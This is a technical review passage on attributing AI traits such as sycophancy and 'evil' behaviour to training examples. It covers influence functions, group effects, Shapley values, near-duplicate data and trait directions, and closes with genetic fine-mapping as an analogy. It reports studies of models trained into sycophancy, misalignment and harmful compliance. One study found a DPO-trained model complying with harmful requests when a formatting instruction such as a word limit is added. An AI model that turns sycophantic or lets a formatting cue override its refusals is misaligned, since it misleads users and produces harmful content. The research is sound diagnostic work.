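Statisticians have long known a version of this problem as masking, in which one outlier hides the effect of another. Huang and colleagues illustrated it by drawing 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and adding ten outliers far to the right. A regression on all the points gives a slope of 0.52, and without the outliers it gives −0.99. Removing only one outlier barely moves the line because the other nine remain. They then used several methods to look for the ten points whose removal would change the slope most. Summing influence scores selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, as did summing the exact effects of removing each point alone. Removing either selection left the slope positive.

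They also proved that this can happen with only two points. As a pair of neighbouring points moves away from the rest of the data, the sum of the effects of removing each point alone tends to zero, regardless of the effect of removing both.

A lone outlier causes a different error. When Huang and colleagues added one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), the slope changed from nearly −1 to nearly 1. The point's influence score was still tiny because the fitted line passed so close to it that it had almost no residual. Refitting without the point reveals its effect. Better single-example scores can therefore fix this error, but they can't fix masking.

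Hu and colleagues divide masking into two phenomena. Amplification occurs when the effect of removing a group is much larger than the sum of its members' effects. For $c$ identical copies in a linear regression, they derive the exact ratio between removing all of them and removing one:

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

Here $h$ is the leverage of one copy, which measures how strongly a training point determines the model's prediction at that same point. If the effects were additive, the ratio would be $c$. In the example with 100 copies, $h$ is 1/110 and the ratio is 1,090. The ratio has no upper limit, because $ch$ approaches 1 as the copies come to determine the fit alone.

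Cancellation occurs when removing a group of examples has less effect than removing only part of it. Suppose a model's rate of sycophantic agreement is 30%. It falls to 20% without example A, to 28% without example B, and to 22% without both. Each example has a positive score because removing it alone lowers the rate, but once A is gone, removing B raises the rate from 20% to 22%.

Either phenomenon can cause the usual procedure of removing the top-scored examples to fail. If the training set contains the earlier family of 100 copies and 100 unrelated examples that each raise the trait score by 0.002 through other parameters, every unrelated example will outscore every copy. Removing the top 100 will then lower the trait score by 0.2, when removing the family would have lowered it by 0.909. Cancellation causes the opposite mistake of removing examples that should have stayed.

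### What the adaptive greedy method repairs

The adaptive greedy method, which recalculates every score after each removal, found exactly the ten outliers in the experiment above. It handles cancellation because it rescores B after removing A. Hu and colleagues proved that it finds the best pair to remove in such cases, as long as the example with the largest individual effect belongs to that pair. They also compared it with one-pass selection on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The sets chosen by the adaptive method were more influential on average at every size they tried.

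Amplification is harder. In the example above, each copy's score starts at 0.00083 and reaches 0.002 only after about 40 copies have been removed. The greedy method never removes that many, because it removes the unrelated examples first and can't undo a choice. Hu and colleagues prove that it fails in a similar arrangement, with two groups of copies where the group that is less influential as a whole has the higher individual effects.

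Huang and colleagues found no realistic failure of the method, but they used an easier standard than Hu and colleagues. They count it as a success if the method finds any small set that reverses the conclusion, which is the question behind the Perturbation-Inducing Proportion. Hu and colleagues require the method to find the most influential set of a given size. The easier standard is often enough for researchers who want to eliminate a trait, provided they have the resources to retrain after every removal.

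### How well summed scores predict real group effects

These examples are extreme by design. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested more ordinary data, using logistic regression on five datasets that covered hospital readmissions, spam, two kinds of image, and relations between chemicals and diseases. They made 1,700 groups from each dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the test hard, they formed most groups from examples that had similar feature values, similar gradients, the same class, or high influence on the same test example. They then compared each group's summed influence with the effect of removing the group and retraining.

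The rankings of groups by summed score and by real effect agreed closely, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. But the summed scores were often far from the real effect in size, and they usually understated it, except for groups with negative influence on the test loss.

Naturally occurring groups gave similar results. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the summed influence of each worker's examples correlated with that worker's effect on test performance, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written didn't predict that worker's influence.

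For researchers who only want to know which of several sources matters most, this is encouraging. Koh and colleagues could not explain it, however, and their own theory allows much worse results. They constructed artificial data on which a group's summed influence and its estimated effect have opposite signs. They also derived a general form of the understatement factor for removing $m$ copies of one example:

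$$\frac{1}{1 - m\,\phi''\,x^\top H^{-1}x}.$$

In this expression $x$ is the example's feature vector, $\phi''$ is the curvature of its loss, and $H$ is the curvature matrix of the whole training loss. Setting $m = 100$, $\phi'' = 1$, $x = 1$ and $H = 110$ gives 11 again. The factor is large when few of the remaining examples point in the same direction as the copies. The estimates still rank groups correctly if the factor is similar for every group, but they may not if it varies widely, even though every estimate errs on the same side. The factor could easily vary widely in a dataset where some habits come from one large template and others from thousands of unrelated conversations.

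### Corrections to the group estimate

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a term for interactions within the group. If a group $U$ makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, and $\theta^{(1)}$ is the first-order change in the parameters, the extra term is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(I - H^{-1}\bar{H}_U\right)\theta^{(1)},$$

where $\bar{H}_U$ is the average curvature of the loss on the group's own examples. The term grows with the size of the group, and it depends on how the group's curvature differs from that of the dataset.

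When Basu and colleagues removed half of the training examples from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the estimate's correlation with retraining results by over 55%. For groups from a single class, the improvement was at least 15% at every group size. The correction made little difference for small random groups because the first-order estimate was already good.

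A second-order correction still greatly underestimates the effect when copies dominate. In the 100-copy example, the true effect is 11 times the first-order estimate, and this factor is the sum of the infinite series $1 + \frac{10}{11} + \left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \cdots$. First-order influence includes only the first term and predicts an effect of 0.083. Adding the second term raises the prediction to 0.158, but the true effect is 0.909. Getting within 10% of it would take 25 terms.

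A Newton step avoids the series by using the curvature of the data that remain after the removal. It moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss on those data, taken at the current parameters. The step is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in the 100-copy example. Koh and colleagues also found it very accurate on most of their datasets.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, explain when the extra work pays off. They analyse a logistic regression with $d$ parameters and $n$ examples whose features follow a Gaussian distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, removing $m$ random examples gives a Newton step an average error proportional to $md/n^2$. The average gap between the Newton and influence estimates is proportional to

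$$\frac{m^{3/2}d^{1/2} + m^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}.$$

Dividing the gap by the Newton step's error gives $\sqrt{m/d} + \sqrt{d/m}$. With 100 times as many parameters as removed examples, the gap is on the order of ten times as large as the Newton step's error, and almost all of the influence function's error comes from using the old curvature.

The number of parameters in a language model also far exceeds the number of examples a researcher would remove, but the theorem doesn't cover language models because it assumes a convex loss and requires both $d$ and $m$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. A Newton step also needs a new inverse curvature matrix for each group, whereas the influence function can use the same one for every group.

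Rubinstein and Hopkins study two additive approximations that take less computation. Rescaled influence takes a separate Newton step for each example and adds the results. Doubly rescaled influence also multiplies the total by $n/(n-m)$ to account for removing $m$ of the $n$ examples. In their Gaussian setting, both come close to the Newton step for the worst choice of $m$ examples, and doubly rescaled influence also does so for random choices.

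Neither rescaling would help with the 100 copies. The exact effect of removing one copy is 0.00083, so rescaled influence still gives a total of 0.083. If the copies were part of a dataset of 10,000 examples, the second rescaling would add 1% to that total. This is consistent with the guarantees, which allow for an unlucky choice of examples to remove but assume that the examples are independent and Gaussian, so none are copies of one another.

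There is less evidence from neural networks. Basu and colleagues tested first- and second-order influence estimates on a small network with two hidden layers. Both underestimated the effects of groups, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce AirRep, a method for language models that learns group effects from retraining instead of deriving them. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each, then trained a text encoder to predict which subsets would help with a given test example. AirRep takes a weighted average of the examples in a group, giving more weight to those most relevant to the test example. Because the weights sum to 1, each further copy of an example adds less than the one before, much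 as in the formula $k/(k+r)$.

Sun and colleagues compared methods by how well their predictions for training subsets matched the results of actual training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, AirRep averaged 26.2 over four collections of instruction data, and the best gradient-based method averaged 18.5. Even AirRep's predictions leave most of the variation between subsets unexplained. Hu and colleagues doubt the measure because it was designed for methods that add up individual scores, and it may favor methods that assume scores can be added this way.

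### How Shapley values divide credit among copies

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, takes a different approach to examples that overlap. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time in a random order and recording how much each one changes the result when it arrives. An example's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_\pi(i))\right],$$

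where $v$ is the measured result of training on a set and $P_\pi(i)$ is the set of examples that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Whichever copy comes first in an order gets more credit than any later copy, and each copy is equally likely to take any place in the order. In the 100-copy example, each copy gets 0.0091, and the total is the full 0.909.

This fixes the sum, but the equal division is built in from the start. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists the four axioms that single out the Shapley value:

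- An example that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Examples with equal effects in every context get equal credit.
- Credit for a sum of measurements is the sum of the credits.
- All the credits add up to the total result.

*Data Shapley* (2019), which brought the method to machine learning, also requires equal credit for examples with equal effects. Copies have equal effects in every context by definition, so we know without an experiment that they will share the credit equally.

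Other rules divide credit among duplicates differently. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes two sellers, A and B, who offer identical data and each have a Shapley value of one half. If A lists the same data a second time, A's share rises to two thirds and B's falls to one third, although the data are no more useful than before. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that sellers don't gain from this kind of copying under the Banzhaf value, which averages an example's effect over all subsets with equal weight.

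*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using records of where data came from. Its rule, Asymmetric Data Shapley, credits original data first, then credits copies for what they add, which is nothing if duplication doesn't improve the model. It is also the only rule that satisfies its own set of axioms. The table applies all four rules to data worth 1 in total, assuming B holds the original.

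| Rule | Shares of A and B | Shares after A lists a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one example | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/4 |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Retraining shows that any copy is enough and that none is necessary if another remains. Every row is consistent with these results, so retraining can't settle which one is right. The choice depends on what the credit is for. Someone who runs a market and wants to pay original authors has a reason to prefer the last row, while a developer investigating a trait may not care who wrote the first copy.

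The order of training can also change the causal effect of data. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which identical data add 5 units of performance at one stage of training but only 1 at the next, because the model has already learned most of what they contain. If the later stage would also have added 5 units to the untrained model, the ordinary Shapley value gives each dataset 3, even though the first actually added 5 and the second added 1.

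An equal split also hides information developers need. An example with a Shapley value of 0.0091 could be independent or one of 100 interchangeable copies. Removing the independent example lowers the trait score by 0.0091, while removing one copy lowers it by a tenth as much. A credible set, which geneticists use for correlated causes, identifies the group of candidates without dividing credit among them.

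### Near-duplicates that survive deduplication

Developers often delete near-duplicates before training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to try to tell whether a particular text was in its training data. The usual test sets a threshold using texts that were absent from the training data and had no near-duplicates there. Liu and colleagues separately varied whether the exact text was present and whether its near-duplicates were.

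Researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model many times on random selections of articles from 200 families of syndicated news articles. They then applied a test for whether an article had been in the training data, with a threshold meant to misjudge only 1% of absent articles as present. When an article was absent but its relatives from the same family were in the training data, the test judged it present 99.7% of the time. For articles without relatives, the error rate stayed close to 1%. In a second experiment, with Wikipedia passages and a smaller model, the presence of relatives raised the error rate from 1.4% to 81%.

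Liu and colleagues then removed near-duplicates with a standard tool and trained again. The tool treats two texts as duplicates if at least 80% of all their distinct five-token sequences appear in both, so families with less overlap remained. With a threshold meant to allow 5% errors, the test wrongly judged about 92% of absent articles to be present when the overlap was between 50% and 70%, and about 99% when it was between 70% and 80%.

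Anyone who took these results as attribution would be blaming an article that the model never saw. The evidence for the family was much better. Liu and colleagues measured how well the model's scores separated two conditions, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The scores reached 0.98 for detecting whether a family was present, but only 0.75 for detecting the exact article when the family was present in both conditions.

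How fully near-duplicates can replace an example also depends on the training task. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same news texts, either to classify them or to predict their next tokens. When paraphrases were present, the exact text was almost undetectable after classification training (0.53) but perfectly detectable after next-token training (1.00). Next-token training on a text leaves a trace of its exact wording that training on paraphrases doesn't.

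For traits, the wording of the examples matters less than the habit they teach. When Liu and colleagues replaced the syndicated articles with paraphrases that shared almost no wording, the error rate fell to 10%, still above the intended 5%. But they measured how well the model predicted one specific passage, whereas a trait score measures behaviour across many prompts. A few hundred flattering replies in different words would pass a filter that looks for shared sequences, and all of them could still teach the model to flatter.

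## Scoring training examples against a whole trait

To score training examples for a trait, researchers also have to choose what to measure the examples' influence on. If they use a single response to represent the trait, an example can score highly because it shares that response's wording or subject matter, even if it doesn't contribute to the trait.

For example, in *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of neutral replies and extreme political opinions, then asked it how to take revenge on someone. It recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. To see what kinds of training data influenced this answer, they grouped the examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into separately interpretable features. The most influential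 groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, which do little to explain why the model recommended violence.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured how often this happens. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that have some property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. For test items that a model got right only if it had trained on those sentences, they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property. With the best influence method, the share was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives like "The boy hurt himself". A plain keyword search found reflexives every time. For facts, the share was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, for example Paris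 but not France.

Most of the top sentences without the target construction still offered indirect support. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "himself". But a researcher who read only the top ten sentences would often misjudge what the model had learned from.

These grammar results already include a correction. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked examples by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence, $s^+$, and on a nearly identical incorrect one, $s^-$:

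$$\Delta I(z) = I_{s^+}(z) - I_{s^-}(z).$$

Comparing influence on the two sentences cancels out whatever they share. For reflexives, ranking training examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone wasn't enough. The equivalent for sycophancy would be to compare a sycophantic and an honest reply to the same prompt.

### Averaging over many prompts

Suppose the query gradient for each prompt is the sum of a trait part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-specific part. If the prompt-specific parts are independent and have mean zero, averaging over $m$ prompts preserves the trait part and shrinks the prompt-specific part by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$. If the prompt-specific part starts out ten times as long as the trait part, it would be about half as long as the trait part after averaging over 400 prompts. The average would still include the effects of features that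 all the prompts share, such as the chat format.

Averaging adds little computing time because influence is linear in the query gradient. A program can average the gradients of 400 responses first, then go through the training data only once.

Researchers still need a gradient for each prompt, which is a problem when the trait score comes from a judge. Reinforcement learning offers a solution. The expected score on a prompt $x$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,s(y)$ over all possible responses $y$, where $s(y)$ is the judge's score. Its gradient is

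$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model itself would write, so sampling a few responses gives an estimate. Only the model needs a gradient, and the judge can be anything that returns a number. With $k$ responses to each of $P$ prompts, the query gradient becomes

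$$G = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i\right)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i),$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average score on prompt $i$. Subtracting it gives the responses opposite signs: two responses with scores of 8 and 2 get weights of +3 and −3. This does the same job as the contrast between correct and incorrect sentences. *GradAlign* (2026) uses a similar average, without a curvature matrix, to choose problems for reinforcement learning.

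*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* builds this kind of query from 44 prompts with 10 responses each. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its responses to the test prompts were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the most influence reduced this to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate. A query built from half of the test prompts worked as well on the full set as one built from all of them, so the scores didn't depend only on how closely examples resembled the test prompts.

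### Replacing the query with a trait direction

A trait direction avoids particular wording in another way. The best-known kind is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in plain language. It compares a model's activations in two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and takes the difference between the averages:

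$$v = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{trait}}\, a(x, y) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{no trait}}\, a(x, y).$$

Here $a(x, y)$ is the vector of activations at a chosen layer when the model processes prompt $x$ and response $y$. Any systematic difference between the groups contributes to $v$. If the sycophantic responses are also longer and more cheerful, $v$ will partly measure length and cheerfulness.

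Yang and colleagues guard against this by comparing pairs of responses that differ in only one token, the letter A or B. Each of their 450 prompts states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two answers, and the agreeing answer is A exactly half the time. They tested the direction by adding it to the models' activations while the models answered 20 open-ended prompts. A judge's average sycophancy rating, out of 100, rose from 23 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. For Olmo 3 it rose only from 27.2 to 28, well within the margin of error, although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.2.

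*Concept Influence* puts a direction like this into the influence function. The measurement is no longer the log-probability of a response but the activation along $v$ when the model processes a test input $q$, which is $f_v(q) = v^\top a(q)$. The rest of the formula stays the same:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

This score estimates how much extra weight on example $z$ would increase the activation along the trait direction. It still depends on $q$, because an example can affect the activation more on some inputs than on others. Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's own responses for $q$, either the one or the five that a judge rates highest for the trait. For the answer about revenge, the most influential groups of examples were now about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

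### From influence to projection

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as ordinary influence. Kowal and colleagues show that two much faster scores follow from it after a series of simplifications. Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ be the matrices of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, for the test input and the training example. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta f_v(q) = J_q^\top v, \qquad \nabla_\theta L(z) = J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z).$$

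Replacing the curvature matrix $H$ with the identity matrix gives

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_q J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z).$$

Replacing $J_q J_z^\top$ with the identity as well leaves $-v^\top \nabla_a L(z)$. The vector $-\nabla_a L(z)$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. A rough substitute is the difference between the activations on the training response $y$ and on the response $y'$ that the model would currently write. This gives the projection difference, a score that Chen and colleagues had already proposed:

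$$\text{PD}(z) = v^\top\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right].$$

The simplest score, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter, drops the second term and uses only $v^\top a(x, y)$.

The second term matters when a model already has some of the trait. Suppose one training response has a projection of 3.2 onto the sycophancy direction, but the model's own response would have had a projection of 3. Another training response has a projection of 1, where the model's own would have had 0. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, although it would teach the model almost nothing new. The projection difference is 0.2 for the first example and 1 for the second.

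On 1,000 training examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142, and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the time to compute the inverse curvature matrix. The derivation doesn't bound the error from these simplifications, so only retraining can show whether the faster scores are good enough.

Dropping the curvature matrix also changes how duplicates are scored, because that matrix was the only part of the formula that depended on the rest of the training data. In the earlier one-parameter model, $\theta$ starts at 0 and each copy pulls it towards 1, so each copy has a projection difference of 1 however many others there are. Summing these scores makes a family of 100 copies look 100 times as important as a single example, when its true effect is 10 times as large. Summed influence scores made the family and the single example look equally important. The projection's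 error is more useful for filtering, because all 100 copies get the same high score, so removing the top-ranked examples removes the whole family.

### What happened when Kowal and colleagues filtered

Kowal and colleagues compared the four scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four fine-tuning datasets that contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, respectively. Half of each dataset was harmless. After scoring every example, they removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained, and had a judge rate the new model from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and for a trait they called "evil".

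For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence on all four datasets. The two projection scores also beat ordinary influence when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They did worse when the data looked nothing like the test questions, and Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the mathematics solutions. Kowal and colleagues also found that training on only the most influential code examples gave an evil score of about 10, compared with about 1 for training on all the code data.

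The sycophancy results were similar. In Qwen, Concept Influence and the projection difference both beat ordinary influence on every dataset, and the projection difference was best for opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, scoring about 5 before fine-tuning, so it helped to subtract what the model would have written anyway. In Llama, the scores based on a direction again beat ordinary influence, and Vector Filter did well on opinions and medical advice.

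The ordinary influence scores in these experiments used only one to five responses as the query. The trait direction worked better than these narrow queries, but the experiments did not test it against an average over several hundred judged responses, like the one in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. The sycophancy also came from data in which half of the examples had plainly harmful content, and ordinary assistant data rarely divides so clearly.

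Another experiment used real conversations from the OpenAssistant collection, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. Part of that difference may come from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose as data was added.

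### Comparing preference pairs with the change caused by training

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, adapts trait directions to preference pairs. It investigates an unplanned side effect of training OLMo 2 7B with DPO. After SFT, the model refused harmful requests with or without a formatting instruction, but after DPO it often complied when the request included one. For example, the DPO-trained model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request.

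Their method uses two differences, both calculated with the activations of the SFT checkpoint. The first describes how training changed the behaviour. For $n$ prompts where the two checkpoints respond differently,

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i, y_i^{\text{DPO}}) - a(x_i, y_i^{\text{SFT}})\right].$$

The second describes what a preference pair teaches:

$$d_j = a(x_j, y_j^{\text{chosen}}) - a(x_j, y_j^{\text{rejected}}).$$

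The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between $d_j$ and $b$, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Nobody has to describe the trait in advance, because $b$ comes from what the model did before and after training.

Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that OLMo 2 complied with only after DPO and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. Adding the resulting $b$ to the SFT checkpoint's activations made that checkpoint comply too, but almost only when the prompt contained such an instruction. They then scored all 378,000 preference pairs. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied.

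Next, they removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the DPO stage. On 120 requests from real users, the harmful response rate fell by 63% compared with a model retrained on all the data. The reduction was larger than when they removed pairs at random or chose them using a language model's toxicity ratings or LESS, a gradient-based influence method that they adapted to DPO. With the smallest removals, however, the ratings and LESS reduced harmful responses more. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the direction, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model.

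Two other interventions reduced the behaviour more, but their results aren't directly comparable with the filtering test. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs reduced it by 78%, which overstates how much those pairs had contributed, because swapping them also trains the model against the behaviour. Dropping every pair that included a response from any of four of the 20 response-writing models reduced it by 84%. If the 20 models had appeared equally often, this would have removed about 37% of all pairs, compared with 8% in the filtering test.

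The OLMo 2 data contained overt examples of the behaviour. When Blank and colleagues applied the same method to Olmo 3, it barely reduced sycophantic agreement, which has no overt examples in that model's preference data.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors, so a tiny difference in the right direction counts as much as a large one. Yang and colleagues avoid it because it would favour short examples regardless of content. Sindlinger and colleagues had this problem when they scaled gradients to equal length, and 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

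### Asking a language model to judge

A judge can also score examples directly, without access to the trained model's activations or gradients. Goodfire asked GPT-5-mini to rate the toxicity of both responses in each pair from 0 to 100, then ranked the pairs by the difference. Asking it to also consider how well the responses followed formatting instructions, which were part of what triggered the behaviour, didn't improve the filtering. Jiao, Gao and colleagues found in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* that prompting a language model can approximate gradient-based scores, but whether it does depends on how similar the data are.

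A classifier can accurately recognise bad examples without identifying which ones have an effect on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* tested WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses, on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. Given one bad example and one good one, WildGuard ranked the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time, while EK-FAC influence ranked the bad one higher 91.7% of the time. Yet filtering with WildGuard worked no better than filtering by influence. When all the advice was bad, removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference to misalignment.

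The same researchers also had a language model rate the bad advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the user's vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

One reason may be that an example's effect depends on the model. A judge that rates only the text gives an example the same score whichever model will train on it. Influence scores for the advice examples had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 across repeated training runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering Olmo 3's data with its own influence scores generally worked better than using another model's.

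Judges can do well when the cause of a trait is visible in the text. Rosser and Lee found that a judge was their best method on the reckless financial advice testbed, but for most ordinary assistant traits, no method beat removing examples at random.

### Resemblance, cause and the number of causes

A high projection shows that the model represents a training example in a way that resembles the trait, but the example may still have no effect, for instance because other data already taught the same thing. Yang and colleagues projected samples of training data from every stage onto their sycophancy direction and found that the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family came from SFT. Many of the high-scoring texts described named people and used words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the low-scoring ones were drier and more factual. The high-scoring texts might teach sycophancy,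 or the direction might partly measure a cheerful tone. They didn't retrain without these texts, and they describe the projections as suggestive and not causally definitive.

A direction can also reliably separate two datasets without showing how their effects differ. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to accept the same seven false facts. Of eight trait directions, only sycophancy distinguished the two kinds of training data for every fact. But the paper calls this the hardest result to interpret as a sign of the misalignment it was studying, and notes that such a screen can detect only traits researchers chose in advance.

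Large samples don't solve this problem, because scores of similar examples tend to be wrong together. If a direction partly measures cheerfulness, every cheerful reply scores too high, and averaging over more cheerful replies leaves the error in place. Suppose the errors in $m$ scores all have the same variance and any two have a correlation of $\rho$. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

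$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent scores. With 10,000 examples and a correlation of just 0.01, that is 99.

This affects how much confidence to place in small differences between datasets. In Olmo 3, the preference data had an average projection of 0.066 and the SFT data 0.052, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. But those intervals include only the uncertainty from the choice of examples, not any uncertainty in the direction itself. In Tülu 3, SFT data scored higher than preference data when Yang and colleagues calculated the scores with the final model, but the two were comparable with the base model.

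Retraining can show that a set of top-ranked examples has an effect, but not how many separate causes the set contains. The 30,000 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri removed could contain thousands of independent causes or a few large groups of similar pairs, and the 63% reduction is consistent with either. Their search for the response-writing models responsible was just as ambiguous, because each of their four rankings gave a different set of four models.

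## Credible sets: how genetic fine-mapping handles correlated causes

Geneticists also have to count separate causes among candidates that resemble one another. They often have strong evidence that a stretch of DNA affects a trait, but can't tell which of its variants is responsible. Fine-mapping uses statistical methods to narrow down the candidates. Its main output is the credible set, a group of candidates with a stated probability that at least one has a real effect. Credible sets are a natural model for reporting groups of training examples instead of single ones.

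### Variants that people inherit together

People's DNA differs at millions of positions. The most common kind of difference, or variant, is the single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), where a single DNA letter varies between people. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests each variant separately for a correlation with a trait such as height. Li and Zhou explain in *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants* that these studies have linked thousands of variants to diseases and other traits, but that many of these variants probably have no effect of their own.

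Genetic variants that lie close together tend to be correlated, which is called linkage disequilibrium. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so a child who inherits one variant usually inherits its neighbours too. A variant with no effect on height will therefore be associated with height if it usually accompanies one that affects it. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) used real DNA data from 574 people, in which half of the variants had a correlation above 0.9 with at least eight others. Some variants were strongly correlated with hundreds of others, and pairs with a correlation of exactly 1 are common in such studies.

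Like training examples that always appear together, perfectly correlated variants are impossible to separate. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ record who carries each variant, and that $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their effects on a trait $y$, with random noise $e$. If everyone who carries one variant also carries the other, then $x_1 = x_2$ and

$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + e = (b_1 + b_2)\,x_1 + e.$$

When two variants are perfectly correlated, the data depend only on the sum of their effects. Effects of 1 and 0 predict the same trait values as effects of 0 and 1, so the two cases can't be distinguished at any sample size. If the correlation $r$ is slightly below 1, more data help, but estimating each effect as precisely as if the variants were uncorrelated takes $1/(1-r^2)$ times as many people. That is about 50 times as many for a correlation of 0.99 and 500 times for 0.999.

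Picking the variant with the strongest association doesn't solve the problem. If all variants are on the same scale, the association that a study expects to find for variant $j$ is

$$\sum_k r_{jk}\,b_k,$$

where $r_{jk}$ is its correlation with variant $k$. Suppose two uncorrelated variants each have an effect of 0.1, and a third has no effect but a correlation of 0.7 with both. The third variant's expected association is 0.14, which is larger than that of either real cause.

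Stepwise selection can make the same mistake. It picks the variant with the strongest association, adjusts for it, and repeats until no significant association remains. Li and Zhou illustrate this with five variants, of which the third and fifth have real effects. The fourth is correlated with both and has the strongest association. Stepwise selection picks the fourth and then the fifth. It misses the third because the fourth already accounts for most of the third's signal.

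### Four variables with two real effects

Wang and colleagues use a small example to show what a good answer would look like. The example has four variables, with $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$. Variables 1 and 4 have real effects. The table shows what different approaches return when there are plenty of data.

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Lasso | One variable from each pair, chosen arbitrarily |
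| Elastic net | All four variables |
| False discovery control | No variables |
| Posterior inclusion probabilities | About 0.5 for each variable |
| Credible sets | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |

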